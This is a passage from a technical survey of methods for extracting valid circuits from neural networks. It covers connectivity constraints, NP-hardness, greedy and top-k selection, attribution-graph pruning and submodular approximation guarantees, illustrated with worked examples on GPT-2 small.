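Validity depends on whole paths, and a graph with 32,491 edges has too many paths to list. Nikankin and colleagues instead impose two local rules. Every used component must have at least one selected incoming edge, unless it is s, and at least one selected outgoing edge, unless it is t.

These rules guarantee validity because the computation graph has no cycles. Every used component except t has a selected edge leading out of it, and the component at the other end of that edge is also in use. A walk along selected edges from any used component can therefore stop only at t. It must stop eventually, because the graph has finitely many components and returning to one already visited would make a cycle. By the same argument, following selected edges backwards leads to s. The two walks together form a path from s to t through the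 starting component. Conversely, every component on such a path satisfies both rules.

The argument fails in the undirected networks that biologists study. Suppose three proteins, X, Y and Z, have high scores and are all linked to one another, but no selected link joins them to the rest of the module. Each has selected neighbours. If we replace every link with a pair of arrows, the cycle X→Y→Z→X gives each protein one arrow in and one out. All three satisfy the local rules, but following these arrows only leads around the cycle.

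One way to exclude such a detached cycle is to apply the rule to groups of nodes as well as to single nodes. El-Kebir and Klau (2014), in *Solving the Maximum-Weight Connected Subgraph Problem to Optimality*, choose one selected node as the root. For every group that contains a selected node but not the root, at least one neighbour outside the group must also be selected. The local rule is the special case of a group of one. The group of X, Y and Z violates the constraint even though each node satisfies it alone. With n nodes there are about 2ⁿ groups, so the software adds a group's constraint only when a candidate solution violates it. *Solving generalized maximum-weight connected subgraph problem for network enrichment analysis* (2016) has a version for edges, in which each cut that separates a selected node from the root must contain at least one selected edge.

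Flow constraints can also enforce connectivity. Mosinska, Tarnawski and Fua (2017), in *Active Learning and Proofreading for Delineation of Curvilinear Structures*, trace blood vessels and nerve fibres in microscope images by selecting a connected part of a graph. Their constraints require a flow that enters at the root, runs only along selected edges, and delivers at least one unit to every used node. The flow cannot reach a detached cycle, so the constraints exclude it. An earlier formulation used a separate flow for every node. On the largest of their image graphs, with 2,826 edges, the single flow reduced the solving time from 308 seconds to 2.3.

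Gene regulatory networks have directed edges but still need this extra work, because they contain many feedback loops. *De novo identification of maximally deregulated subnetworks based on multi-omics data* therefore requires a directed path from a root to every selected gene. A transformer's graph has no loops, so it needs only the local rules, at most two per component.

### Why the problem is hard

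The connectivity constraint makes the problem NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and one would also make thousands of other difficult problems solvable in polynomial time. Hanna and colleagues had remarked that an exact solution was "likely NP-hard", and a short reduction from the set cover problem proves it.

The set cover problem is to decide, given a collection of sets that together contain n elements, whether some q of the sets contain all n. We can turn this into a circuit problem by drawing an edge from s to a node for each set, from each set to each of its elements, and from each element to t. The n edges into t have a score of 1, all other edges have a score of 0, and the size limit k is q + 2n.

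Suppose q sets together contain every element. Then we can form a valid circuit from the n edges into t, one edge into each element from one of these q sets that contains it, and the edges from s to the sets used. This circuit has at most q + 2n edges and a score of n.

Conversely, suppose some valid circuit within the limit has a score of n. It must contain all n edges into t. To be valid, it must also contain at least one edge into each element, which uses another n edges. At most q edges remain to join s to the sets, so all the elements are reached through at most q sets, and these sets form a cover. An algorithm that always found the best valid circuit would therefore also solve set cover. *Beyond Tree Embeddings* (2020) describes the same layout, with weights on the edges from the root to the sets, as the standard reduction to the directed Steiner tree problem, where the goal is to link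 a root to a given list of nodes at the lowest total weight.

A transformer's graph has many edges that this construction leaves out. If scores are signed, giving each of these edges a score of −(n + 1) ensures that no circuit with a score of n contains one. Absolute scores can't be negative, so they can't rule edges out this way, but the problem is still hard. Suppose some of the edges from a group of heads in an early layer to a group in a later layer score 1, and every other edge in the graph scores 0. Each head used in the first group needs an incoming edge and each head used in the second needs an outgoing edge, all of which score 0. A circuit with r² + 2r edges can therefore score r² only if it contains r heads from each group and all r² edges between them score 1. Deciding whether two such sets of heads exist is another well-known NP-hard problem.

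Biologists face the same problem. *Active subnetwork recovery with a mechanism-dependent scoring function* reports that Ideker and colleagues proved that finding the highest-scoring connected subnetwork is NP-hard. El-Kebir and Klau add that it is hard even to guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best.

These statements are about the worst case, and a particular network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. El-Kebir and Klau's software took about three minutes to find a provably optimal module in a network with 5,226 nodes and 93,394 edges. On another biological network, with only 3,523 nodes and 4,345 edges, it reached the six-hour time limit with a gap of 0.41% between its best solution and its upper bound.

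Finding the single best path from s to t is easy by comparison. List the components so that every edge points forwards, and for each component v compute

best(v) = the largest value of best(u) + a(u→v) over all edges into v, starting from best(s) = 0.

In the example, best(A) is 0.05 and best(B) is 0.90, so best(t) is the larger of 0.05 + 0.50 and 0.90 + 0.40, which is 1.30. This method, called dynamic programming, processes each edge once. To limit the path to k edges, we can keep a separate best value for each number of edges, which takes at most about k times as long.

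Dynamic programming works because the best way to reach v does not depend on what happens after v. A circuit with several paths lacks this property, since paths can share edges and each shared edge counts only once towards the limit. In the set cover graph, the first path through a set adds the edge from s to that set, and later paths through the same set reuse it without adding to the edge count. Whether a path is worth adding therefore depends on which others are already in the circuit. *MINAR* (2026), a method for neural networks trained to carry out classical algorithms, still builds its circuits from complete paths, so they are always valid, though not necessarily optimal.

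### A size limit or a penalty

Instead of fixing k, a researcher can charge a penalty λ for every edge and maximize

Σ a(e) − λ|C|.

If validity didn't matter, this would amount to keeping every edge whose score is above the threshold λ. Methods that train a mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, use a similar penalty. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the mask is trained to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping the sum of these weights small.

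A penalty is easy to interpret because λ is the logit difference that an edge must contribute to be worth including, but it does not directly control the circuit's size. In the example, with the empty circuit now allowed, all four edges are worth 1.85 − 4λ, the two edges through B are worth 1.30 − 2λ, and the empty circuit is worth 0. All four edges are best until λ reaches 0.275, the two edges through B are best from there until λ reaches 0.65, and the empty circuit is best after that, so no value of λ gives a circuit with one or three edges.

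The example has no valid circuits of those sizes, but a penalty can also skip sizes that do have valid circuits. Suppose we add an edge from A to B with a score of 0.90. The best valid circuits now score 1.30 with two edges, 1.35 with three, 2.25 with four and 2.75 with five. The penalty selects all five edges until λ reaches about 0.483, and above that it selects only two. A researcher willing to examine four edges would want the circuit that scores 2.25, but no value of λ selects it.

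On a graph of the best total score against the number of edges, a penalty can find only the points that a straight line can touch with no other point above it. Here the point for four edges lies just below the line from two edges to five, so a penalty misses it. This can't happen without the validity constraint, because edges are then added in order of score and each adds no more than the one before. Connectivity makes some edges worth adding only together, so the best total can rise slowly and then quickly. A hard limit avoids these gaps and lets us compare methods at equal sizes, as the benchmark does at nine sizes.

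The penalty form is common well beyond circuits. Valan Arasu and Gupta (2026), in *Solving Subgraph Extraction Problems Using ∆Search*, write many graph problems as a reward minus a penalty, neither of which can fall as the subgraph grows. They handle constraints such as planarity by making the penalty infinite when they are broken. This doesn't carry over directly to valid circuits, because the penalty would sometimes have to fall as the circuit grows. Adding s→A to the circuit through B breaks validity, and then adding A→t restores it.

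Researchers can also set a minimum quality and minimize the circuit's size. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes this version as finding the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour above a chosen threshold. This version depends on the model's behaviour rather than a sum of scores. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls the search for such a minimal circuit intractable as well.

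### How little connectivity excludes in a transformer

The connectivity constraint makes optimization hard, but it does not rule out many circuits. Every head and MLP in GPT-2 small can read the embedding directly and write directly to the output, so two edges are enough to put any of them on a path from s to t. The model has 156 heads and MLPs, so adding a fixed set of 312 edges turns any selection of edges into a valid circuit. These 312 edges are less than 1% of the graph, so they use little of the size limit when a circuit can keep 10% or 50% of the edges.

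Biological networks are far sparser. One network in El-Kebir and Klau's tests, from a lymphoma dataset, has 2,034 nodes and 7,756 edges, so about 0.4% of all possible pairs are neighbours. In GPT-2 small, counting the input and the output as nodes, 94% of pairs are neighbours, and the only pairs without an edge are heads in the same layer. A handful of nodes picked at random from the lymphoma network would rarely form a connected group, while heads picked at random from different layers of GPT-2 small are all linked to one another. Connectivity is therefore very weak evidence that a circuit's parts work together, especially if some of the connecting edges have scores near zero, as s→A does in the example.

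Connectivity matters more when the size limit is tight, because the edges needed to connect the circuit then displace others. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues' pruning eliminated EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. When they started with 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, pruning left 807 edges using EAP scores, 916 using EAP-IG and 970 using EAP-IG with KL divergence.

A valid circuit can also contain heads that receive very little clean information. Nikankin and colleagues' rule requires only one selected edge into a head, and that edge can lead to the query, key or value input. If it leads to the query, the key and value inputs can remain entirely corrupted. The head then uses some clean information to determine where it attends, but it copies only information from the corrupted sentence.

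## Thresholding, greedy search and path-by-path selection

Finding the best valid circuit can take a very long time in the worst case, so most researchers use fast rules that may miss it. Some rules choose edges and then delete the dead ends. Others grow the circuit from the input or the output, or add one complete path at a time.

### Top-k and pruning

The top-k rule of Syed and colleagues keeps the k edges with the highest absolute scores. Pruning then deletes every component, except the input and output, that lacks an incoming or outgoing selected edge. Deleting a component also removes its edges, which can leave a neighbour without an incoming or outgoing edge, so the pruning repeats until nothing changes. The surviving edges are exactly those that lie on a path of selected edges from input to output.

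These steps are fast. Sorting GPT-2 small's edges takes milliseconds, and pruning takes time proportional to the number of selected edges. When Hanna and colleagues moved to larger models, their slowest step was measuring the faithfulness of the finished circuits.

When top-k fails, it is usually because pruning removes some or all of the k edges it selected. In the example graph with components A and B, top-k with k = 2 selects s→B (0.90) and A→t (0.50). These edges do not connect, so pruning deletes both and leaves nothing. With k = 3, top-k also selects B→t (0.40). Pruning then deletes only A→t, leaving the best two-edge circuit, with a score of 1.30.

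It therefore makes sense to count edges after pruning instead of before. Raising k never removes an edge from the pruned circuit, so a researcher can raise it until the next step would exceed the size limit. But a single step can add several edges. If we again add an edge from A to B with a score of 0.90, top-k with pruning leaves two edges at k = 4 and all five at k = 5. A researcher with a limit of four edges then gets the two-edge circuit, which scores 1.30, although a valid four-edge circuit scores 2.25.

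Syed and colleagues also suggest using top-k as a first filter for ACDC, which tests edges by actually patching them. ACDC then runs the model once for each surviving edge instead of once for each edge in the graph. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the combination recovered a circuit found by hand better than EAP alone did.

### Growing the circuit from one end

Hanna and colleagues' greedy search avoids one kind of dead end, components with no path to the output. It starts with a circuit that contains only the output. At each step, it takes the unselected edges that lead into a component already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the component at the other end if it is new. It stops after k steps. Every component has a path to the output because each new one is added with an edge into the existing circuit. Some components may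 still have no input, so pruning follows.

Hanna and colleagues compare the search to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. But Dijkstra's algorithm tracks the total length of each path, while the greedy search uses only the score of the next edge. If the greedy search rescans every edge at each step, it takes time proportional to k times the number of edges. A priority queue, which keeps the candidate edges in order, reduces this to about the time needed to sort the edges.

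On the example graph with k = 2, the search first takes A→t, which scores 0.50, over B→t, which scores 0.40. It then takes B→t over s→A, which scores 0.05. Neither A nor B has a selected incoming edge, so pruning again leaves nothing. The search cannot consider s→B, the strongest edge in the graph, until it has taken B→t. At k = 3 it also takes s→B, and pruning leaves the best two-edge circuit.

The same search can run forwards from the input. Every component then has an input, but some may lack a path to the output. In the example, the search selects s→B and then B→t, which form the best circuit.

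| Method | Edges chosen with k = 2 | Score after pruning, k = 2 | Score after pruning, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | s→B, A→t | 0 | 1.30 |
| Backward greedy | A→t, B→t | 0 | 1.30 |
| Forward greedy | s→B, B→t | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Forward search does better here only because of where the large scores are. If we give s→A, s→B, A→t and B→t the scores 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.90, forward search picks both edges out of s and finds no path to t, while backward search finds the best circuit. Neither direction is reliable in general, and running both takes almost no extra compute.

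A backward search may use up its edges before it connects early-layer components to the input, and there is some evidence that these components matter. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output, and finds that a small subgraph, made up mostly of early-layer components, can reconstruct the most probable part of the output distribution.

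### The missing edge in subject–verb agreement

Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than top-k, but it did not fix EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement, where pruning removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. With both greedy search and top-k, many of the chosen heads had no input.

Much of the damage came from one missing edge, from the token embeddings to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer. Without that edge, MLP 0 can receive clean information only through the 12 heads of its own layer. If the circuit doesn't connect any of those heads to the input, pruning removes MLP 0, then every component that reads only from MLP 0, and so on through the later layers.

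EAP's other choices were reasonable. At around 250 edges, its circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but its faithfulness was poor. Similarly, on IOI, the smallest EAP circuit to include at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

A validity constraint would have prevented the empty circuits, but it would not necessarily have selected the missing edge, because each head can satisfy the constraint by reading the embeddings directly and the circuit can leave out MLP 0. To fix the problem reliably, a method has to give that edge a high score, as EAP-IG did. The total failure did not recur in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, though Hanna and colleagues did not test very small circuits in those models.

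### Separate edges for each token position

An ordinary circuit includes an edge at every token position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each component a separate node at each position. Edges between positions represent attention, the only way information moves between tokens.

Scoring edges separately at each token position prevents some errors. If an edge scores +1 at one token and −1 at another, the sum is zero, so top-k selection on summed scores leaves out the edge even though it matters at both. To see how common such cancellation is, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI with and without cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17%, compared with about 4% between lists made from different samples of prompts.

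Their graph is much larger, averaging about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on IOI and 26 million for Llama-3-8B, so rescanning every edge at each step takes a lot of computation. They select edges with a variant of backward greedy search. It starts from the logits at the last token, because the model gives its answer there, and repeatedly adds the strongest edge into a node already chosen. It then removes every node that cannot be reached from any token's embedding.

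On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction is almost automatic, since an ordinary circuit must keep an edge at all positions even if only one of them matters. Still, removing those extra copies makes the circuit easier to read.

Requiring connectivity also rules out more in this graph. Unlike in the ordinary graph, a component at the word "Mary" cannot write directly to the logits at the end of the sentence. Its output must first pass through an attention edge to a later position. An MLP in the last layer has no path to the answer unless it is at the final token, because no attention follows it. A connected circuit therefore includes some account of how information travels along the sentence.

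### Adding whole paths

*MINAR* avoids dead ends by adding only complete paths. It goes through the edges in descending order of absolute score, skipping any that are already in the circuit. For each other edge, it finds the highest-scoring path from input to output that runs through that edge and adds the whole path. It stops after adding K paths.

On the example graph, the strongest edge is s→B, and the best path through it is s→B→t, so K = 1 gives the best two-edge circuit. The next edge on the list is A→t, which also brings in s→A, so K = 2 gives all four edges. K is the number of paths, so a researcher with a limit on edges has to stop before adding a path that would exceed it.

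Each path search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so the total time is about K times that, plus the initial sort. Two passes of dynamic programming, one from each end of the graph, could reduce this by finding the best path through every edge at once. This works because the best path through an edge consists of the best path from the input to its start, the edge itself and the best path from its end to the output, none of which depends on the circuit so far.

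But ignoring the existing circuit can also add unnecessary edges. A path through a new edge often needs fewer additions if it reuses edges already in the circuit. *MINAR*'s search maximizes the score of the whole path, including any reused edges, so it may choose a path that needs many new edges when another would need only one or two.

The method was tested on graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and update each node using information from its neighbours. One such network had learned to compute shortest distances by imitating the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The method extracted a circuit of 10 edges from the network's 18,240, matching the number that theory predicts. The circuit's error on test graphs was 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578, and removing the circuit raised the error to more than 21,000.

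This shows that the method can find a correct circuit, but the test was easy. Training had included a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and ranking the edges by weight also led to the right circuit. A second network, trained on seven algorithms, was less sparse and had 99,712 edges. Circuits built from 500 paths in this network contained less than 1% of its edges, or fewer than two new edges per path on average, so the paths must have overlapped heavily.

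Paths in a transformer would be harder to keep short. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through a head and an MLP in each of the 12 layers, for a total of 25 edges. If edges are scored by absolute value, a detour through another component raises the path's total whenever the scores of its two edges add up to more than the score of the edge they replace. Four paths of this length with no shared edges would fill a limit of 100 edges, mostly with edges that have individually low scores. A path search for transformers would probably need a penalty for each new edge.

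### Pruning attribution graphs

Some researchers build circuits from learned features instead of heads and MLPs. A feature is a pattern in the model's activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as "the first letter of this word". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using these features, only a few of which are active at once. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes for the part of the MLP output that the features don't reproduce.

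About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with a large direct or indirect influence on the output.

An edge in this attribution graph measures only how much one node adds to the next, whereas an EAP score already includes all downstream effects. To find a node's effect on the output, we therefore have to multiply the edge values along each path from the node to the output and sum the products over all paths.

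Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, set out the calculation. They use attribution graphs to find the features that store a fact so that they can edit it. Let A be a matrix whose entry in row v and column u is the direct effect of u on v. The entries of A² then add up the effects over all two-step paths, those of A³ over all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

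where I is the identity matrix. Since the graph has no cycles, no path is longer than the number of nodes, and the sum ends after finitely many terms.

Suppose the four numbers in the example graph were direct effects of this kind. The path through B would carry 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 from input to output, and the path through A only 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so B would account for 94% of the input's influence. Multiplying scores makes a whole path weak if one of its edges is weak, whereas adding them counts the full 0.50 of A→t however weak the edge into A is.

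Liu and colleagues next rank the nodes by their total influence on a target and rescale the values to sum to 1. They keep nodes from the top of the ranking until their combined influence reaches a set cut-off, discard the rest, and then remove any nodes that no longer feed into anything. With a cut-off of 0.8, the method would keep one node if that node had 80% of the influence, but 80 nodes if 100 nodes had equal shares. The researcher therefore does not directly control the size of the circuit, which depends on how concentrated the computation is.

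Unless the calculation uses absolute values, the cut-off removes a node that raises the output along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another, because the node's total influence is zero. Removing nodes that feed nothing eliminates only one kind of dead end. Error nodes have no incoming edges by design, so a path to the output in the finished graph may begin at an error node instead of at a word in the prompt, which leaves the origin of the information unexplained.

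With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep a tenth of the nodes and lose 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and they built an interactive viewer to help people navigate it.

A cumulative cut-off also requires computing the influence of every node before discarding any. This is a problem for long prompts, because building the graph itself takes a lot of computation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies why models fail on standard benchmarks, including one whose prompts average more than 12,000 tokens. Tan, Zhang and colleagues apply a fixed threshold while they build the graph, so they never trace back from nodes below it. However, the same threshold may keep too much on one prompt and too little on another.

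### Several candidates instead of one

Apart from ACDC, these methods choose a circuit without running the model on it. They all rely on the scores being accurate, but scores are especially noisy when a researcher is explaining the answer to a single prompt, because there are no other prompts to average over. For this case, *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) generates several circuits and keeps the one that works best.

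They write paraphrases of the prompt, usually nine, and compute EAP-IG scores separately for the original and each paraphrase. They use each set of scores to select a circuit of the desired size, then run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the most faithful. They reuse the scores for other circuit sizes, each of which takes ten more runs of the model. For sizes in between, they also propose adding the highest-scoring edges from a good larger circuit to a good smaller one, which needs no runs.

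Ordinary faithfulness is erratic on single prompts, because the clean and corrupted prompts may give nearly the same result, which makes the denominator tiny. Three circuits for multiple-choice questions had values of 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. Wu and Barez therefore use a bounded version, which in terms of the ordinary faithfulness f is

NDF(C) = 1 − min(|1 − f(C)|, 1).

It is 1 when the circuit's result matches the model's and 0 when the two differ by at least as much as the clean and corrupted results do.

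On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) had an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits built from the original prompt's scores alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 52%, to do as well. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not help, perhaps because it lowered the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

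The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because Wu and Barez choose the winner by its NDF on the same prompt for which they report it. Adding candidates can therefore only improve the result, even if the differences in their scores are due to chance. For one IOI prompt, they found that 66 of the 500 edges appeared in every candidate and in the circuit for the whole task. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, but most of each circuit's edges are outside this shared set.

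Better evidence comes from a test that was not used to choose the best circuits. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias and switched off the gender-related features they found in the best and worst circuits for each prompt. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The reduction per feature was also larger for the best circuits, so their advantage was not just due to having more gender-related features. However, the test included only prompts for which at least one circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

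Running the candidates also addresses the additivity error, because it measures the effect of corrupting all the omitted edges together. Instead of getting candidates from paraphrases, a researcher could run the circuits from top-k, both greedy searches and a path search on the same prompts and keep the most faithful one, which takes one evaluation per circuit. If there are enough prompts, setting some aside for a final test would avoid the bias from choosing a circuit and reporting its faithfulness on the same data.

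## Submodular functions and approximation guarantees

The selection rules described so far give each edge a fixed score, whatever else is in the circuit. Two heads that do the same job therefore both count in full, even if the circuit needs only one. We can instead assign a value to the whole set of edges and select greedily, recalculating how much each remaining edge would add after every choice. If the value satisfies two conditions, greedy selection always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value.

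Let F(C) be the value of a set of edges C, with F(∅) = 0. The gain from adding an edge e is F(C ∪ {e}) − F(C). F is monotone if no gain is ever negative. It is submodular if gains never increase as the set grows, so that for every set C inside a larger set D, and every edge e outside D,

F(C ∪ {e}) − F(C) ≥ F(D ∪ {e}) − F(D).

The floor area that a group of security cameras can see has both properties. An extra camera never reduces the area, and it adds less if the others already cover part of its view.

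### The 63% guarantee

Greedy selection starts with the empty set and adds the element with the largest gain at each of k steps. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if F is monotone and submodular, the selected set has at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times the value of the best set of k elements. This fraction is 75% for k = 2 and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows.

The proof bounds the gap between the value of the best set, OPT, and the value of the greedy set so far, G. Because F is monotone, adding all k elements of the best set to the greedy set would bring its value to at least OPT. Because F is submodular, the separate gains of those k elements add up to at least OPT − G, so at least one of them has a gain of (OPT − G)/k or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 −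 1/k)ᵏ OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

The greedy algorithm's guarantee is hard to improve. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed a slower version that tries every possible first element and adds the rest greedily. With k = 100, this raises the guarantee only from 63.4% to 63.8%, and on GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges it would take tens of thousands of times as long. They proved that no algorithm with the same order of computation as this slower version can guarantee more.

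The theorem doesn't help when the objective is a plain sum of scores. Each edge's gain is then always its own score, so the inequality above becomes an equality and greedy selection is the same as top-k, which already finds the best set if validity doesn't matter.

### An objective that saturates

The theorem becomes useful when the objective models overlap between edges. One way to do this is to cap the credit for each prompt:

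F(C) = Σᵢ min(1, Σ aᵢ(e)), where the outer sum is over prompts and the inner sum is over the edges in C.

Here aᵢ(e) is the nonnegative score of edge e on prompt i, and the cap of 1 represents full recovery of the behaviour. An edge's gain on a prompt is the smaller of its score and the room left under the cap. That room can only shrink as the circuit grows, so F is submodular. *CAR* (2026), a method for choosing which pieces of an image a vision-language model should keep processing, has a similar objective but uses the largest score instead of the capped sum.

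A small example has six prompts and six edges, which form three pairs of backups. An edge scores 1 on a prompt if restoring its clean value in an otherwise corrupted run recovers the right answer, and 0 if not.

| Edges | Prompts on which each edge scores 1 | Total score of each edge |
|---|---|---|
| P, P′ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Q, Q′ | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| R, R′ | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |

With a limit of two edges, top-k on the total scores selects P and P′, which cover the same four prompts, so F is 4. Greedy selection on F also starts with P, but P′ would then add nothing, while any of the other four edges adds one prompt, so greedy selection ends with a value of 5. An optimal pair, such as Q and R, covers all six prompts. Greedy selection therefore reaches 83% of the optimum, above the 75% that the theorem guarantees for two elements.

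The scores in this example must come from restoring edges in a corrupted run. With ordinary patching, each edge's backup would compensate for it, so all six edges would score zero.

A researcher who already knows which heads are redundant could cap the credit for each group of heads instead of each prompt. Either way, the objective leaves out backup heads by design, so it does not suit someone who wants to find the whole mechanism.

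### Why faithfulness is not submodular

Even with a saturating objective, the guarantee applies only to F, which is a proxy for faithfulness. A guarantee on faithfulness itself would be more useful, but faithfulness is neither submodular nor monotone.

Redundancy is compatible with submodularity. If either of two routes can carry the behaviour, the first one added to the circuit restores it and the second adds nothing, so returns diminish. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured such redundancy on IOI in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This fits a submodular function, where removing a group of elements lowers its value by at least the sum of the separate losses.

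Joint necessity has the opposite effect. If the behaviour needs both routes, adding the first gains nothing, and adding the second then restores the behaviour in full. Suppose the two routes are worth 1 together and nothing separately, while every other element is worth 0.01 on its own. With a limit of two elements, greedy selection picks two of the others and ends with 0.02 instead of 1, because neither route offers a gain by itself.

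When the elements are single edges, every path through a component contains such a pair. In the example graph from earlier, neither s→A nor A→t has any effect without the other. A greedy search that starts from the empty circuit and measures faithfulness after each addition would therefore find no gain from any edge except a direct one from input to output. Starting from the full graph and deleting edges, as ACDC does, avoids this problem. So does adding whole paths or heads, although some heads still depend on each other to have an effect.

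The same part of a model can be involved in both patterns. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which studies circuits of learned features, describes a feature that responds to words starting with "J". Its joint effect with a feature for given names was 0.156 larger than the sum of their separate effects. With a feature for the name "Jacob", the joint effect was 0.375 smaller than the sum, because the two features carry overlapping evidence.

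Faithfulness is not monotone because some edges hurt performance. For example, adding a negative name mover to a circuit lowers its logit difference. The first step of the proof therefore fails, because adding the whole best set to the current set might not raise its value to OPT. Measuring the distance from the full model's behaviour, as CMD does, doesn't restore monotonicity, because adding a helpful edge increases that distance once a circuit's faithfulness exceeds 1.

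### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify a component's incoming edges by how they combine. In an AND gate the component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes separately. They test EAP, ACDC and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask, on toy models of these gates with two inputs each.

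| Gate | Output with both inputs, one, neither | Edges found by corrupting a clean run | Edges found by restoring a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | Both, with all three methods | One with ACDC or Edge Pruning, none with EAP |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | One with ACDC or Edge Pruning, none with EAP | Both, with all three methods |
| ADDER | 2.5, 1 or 1.5, 0 | Both, with all three methods | Both, with all three methods |

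Most circuit discovery methods corrupt a clean run, so they tend to miss edges into an OR gate, where either input is enough to produce the output. EAP misses both edges because the gradient is zero when both inputs are present. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, since the other is enough, and then keeps the second because removing it would now change the output. The edge it finds therefore depends on the order of the tests.

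Using both directions together reveals the type of gate. Chen and colleagues find one circuit in each direction, with equal numbers of edges. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the circuit from corrupting, OR if only in the circuit from restoring, and ADDER if in both. When edges were removed in GPT-2 small on IOI, the effects were consistent with these labels. Removing two AND edges from the same component did about as much damage as removing one, removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function.

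The proportions of the three edge types depend on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also found few AND edges. These proportions are weak evidence about the model itself, because the labels depend on where each circuit is cut off. If one of the two circuits is too small, the ADDER edges missing from it are labelled AND or OR.

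Combining the two directions gave circuits with the same number of edges whose removal damaged the model more, but their faithfulness was generally about the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage hard to demonstrate. EAP was the exception, as its combined scores gave clearly better faithfulness.

The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Part of the improvement for Edge Pruning may arise simply because the combined version averages two separately trained masks, which reduces random variation in any case.

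Redundancy can also reverse a ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the name movers scored 0.14 on IOI, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When they held downstream components at their clean values to prevent them from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Gong and colleagues instead remove the known name movers and look for heads whose effect then grows. By this measure, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the ordinary scores they tested. Their method needs a known set of primary heads.

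### Weaker guarantees

A function that is only roughly submodular can still have a guarantee. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how far a function departs from submodularity with the submodularity ratio γ. For a current set L and a group S of up to k new elements, divide the sum of the elements' separate gains by the gain from adding the whole group:

γ = min Σ [F(L ∪ {e}) − F(L)] / [F(L ∪ S) − F(L)], with the sum over the elements e of S.

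The minimum is over all such groups S and all sets L that the greedy search might build. A submodular function has a ratio γ of at least 1. For a monotone function, the best remaining element closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k, so the same proof gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ). That is 39% when γ is 0.5 and about 10% when γ is 0.1. In an AND gate, each input adds nothing on its own, so γ is zero and there is no guarantee.

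For variable selection in linear regression, Das and Kempe also analysed the equivalent of top-k, which picks the variables that predict best on their own. Its guarantee is γ/λ, where λ ranges from 1 for unrelated variables to nearly k for near-copies. With 100 near-copies, the guarantee would be about 1% at best. Overlap weakens the guarantee for top-k but not the one for greedy selection, while joint necessity weakens both.

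If joint necessity is typical, the approximation guarantees are weaker. A function is supermodular if the gain from adding an element grows as the set grows. *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (2025) gives algorithms for such functions, but the fraction of the optimum they guarantee shrinks as a power of the number of elements or the size limit, with or without a connectivity constraint.

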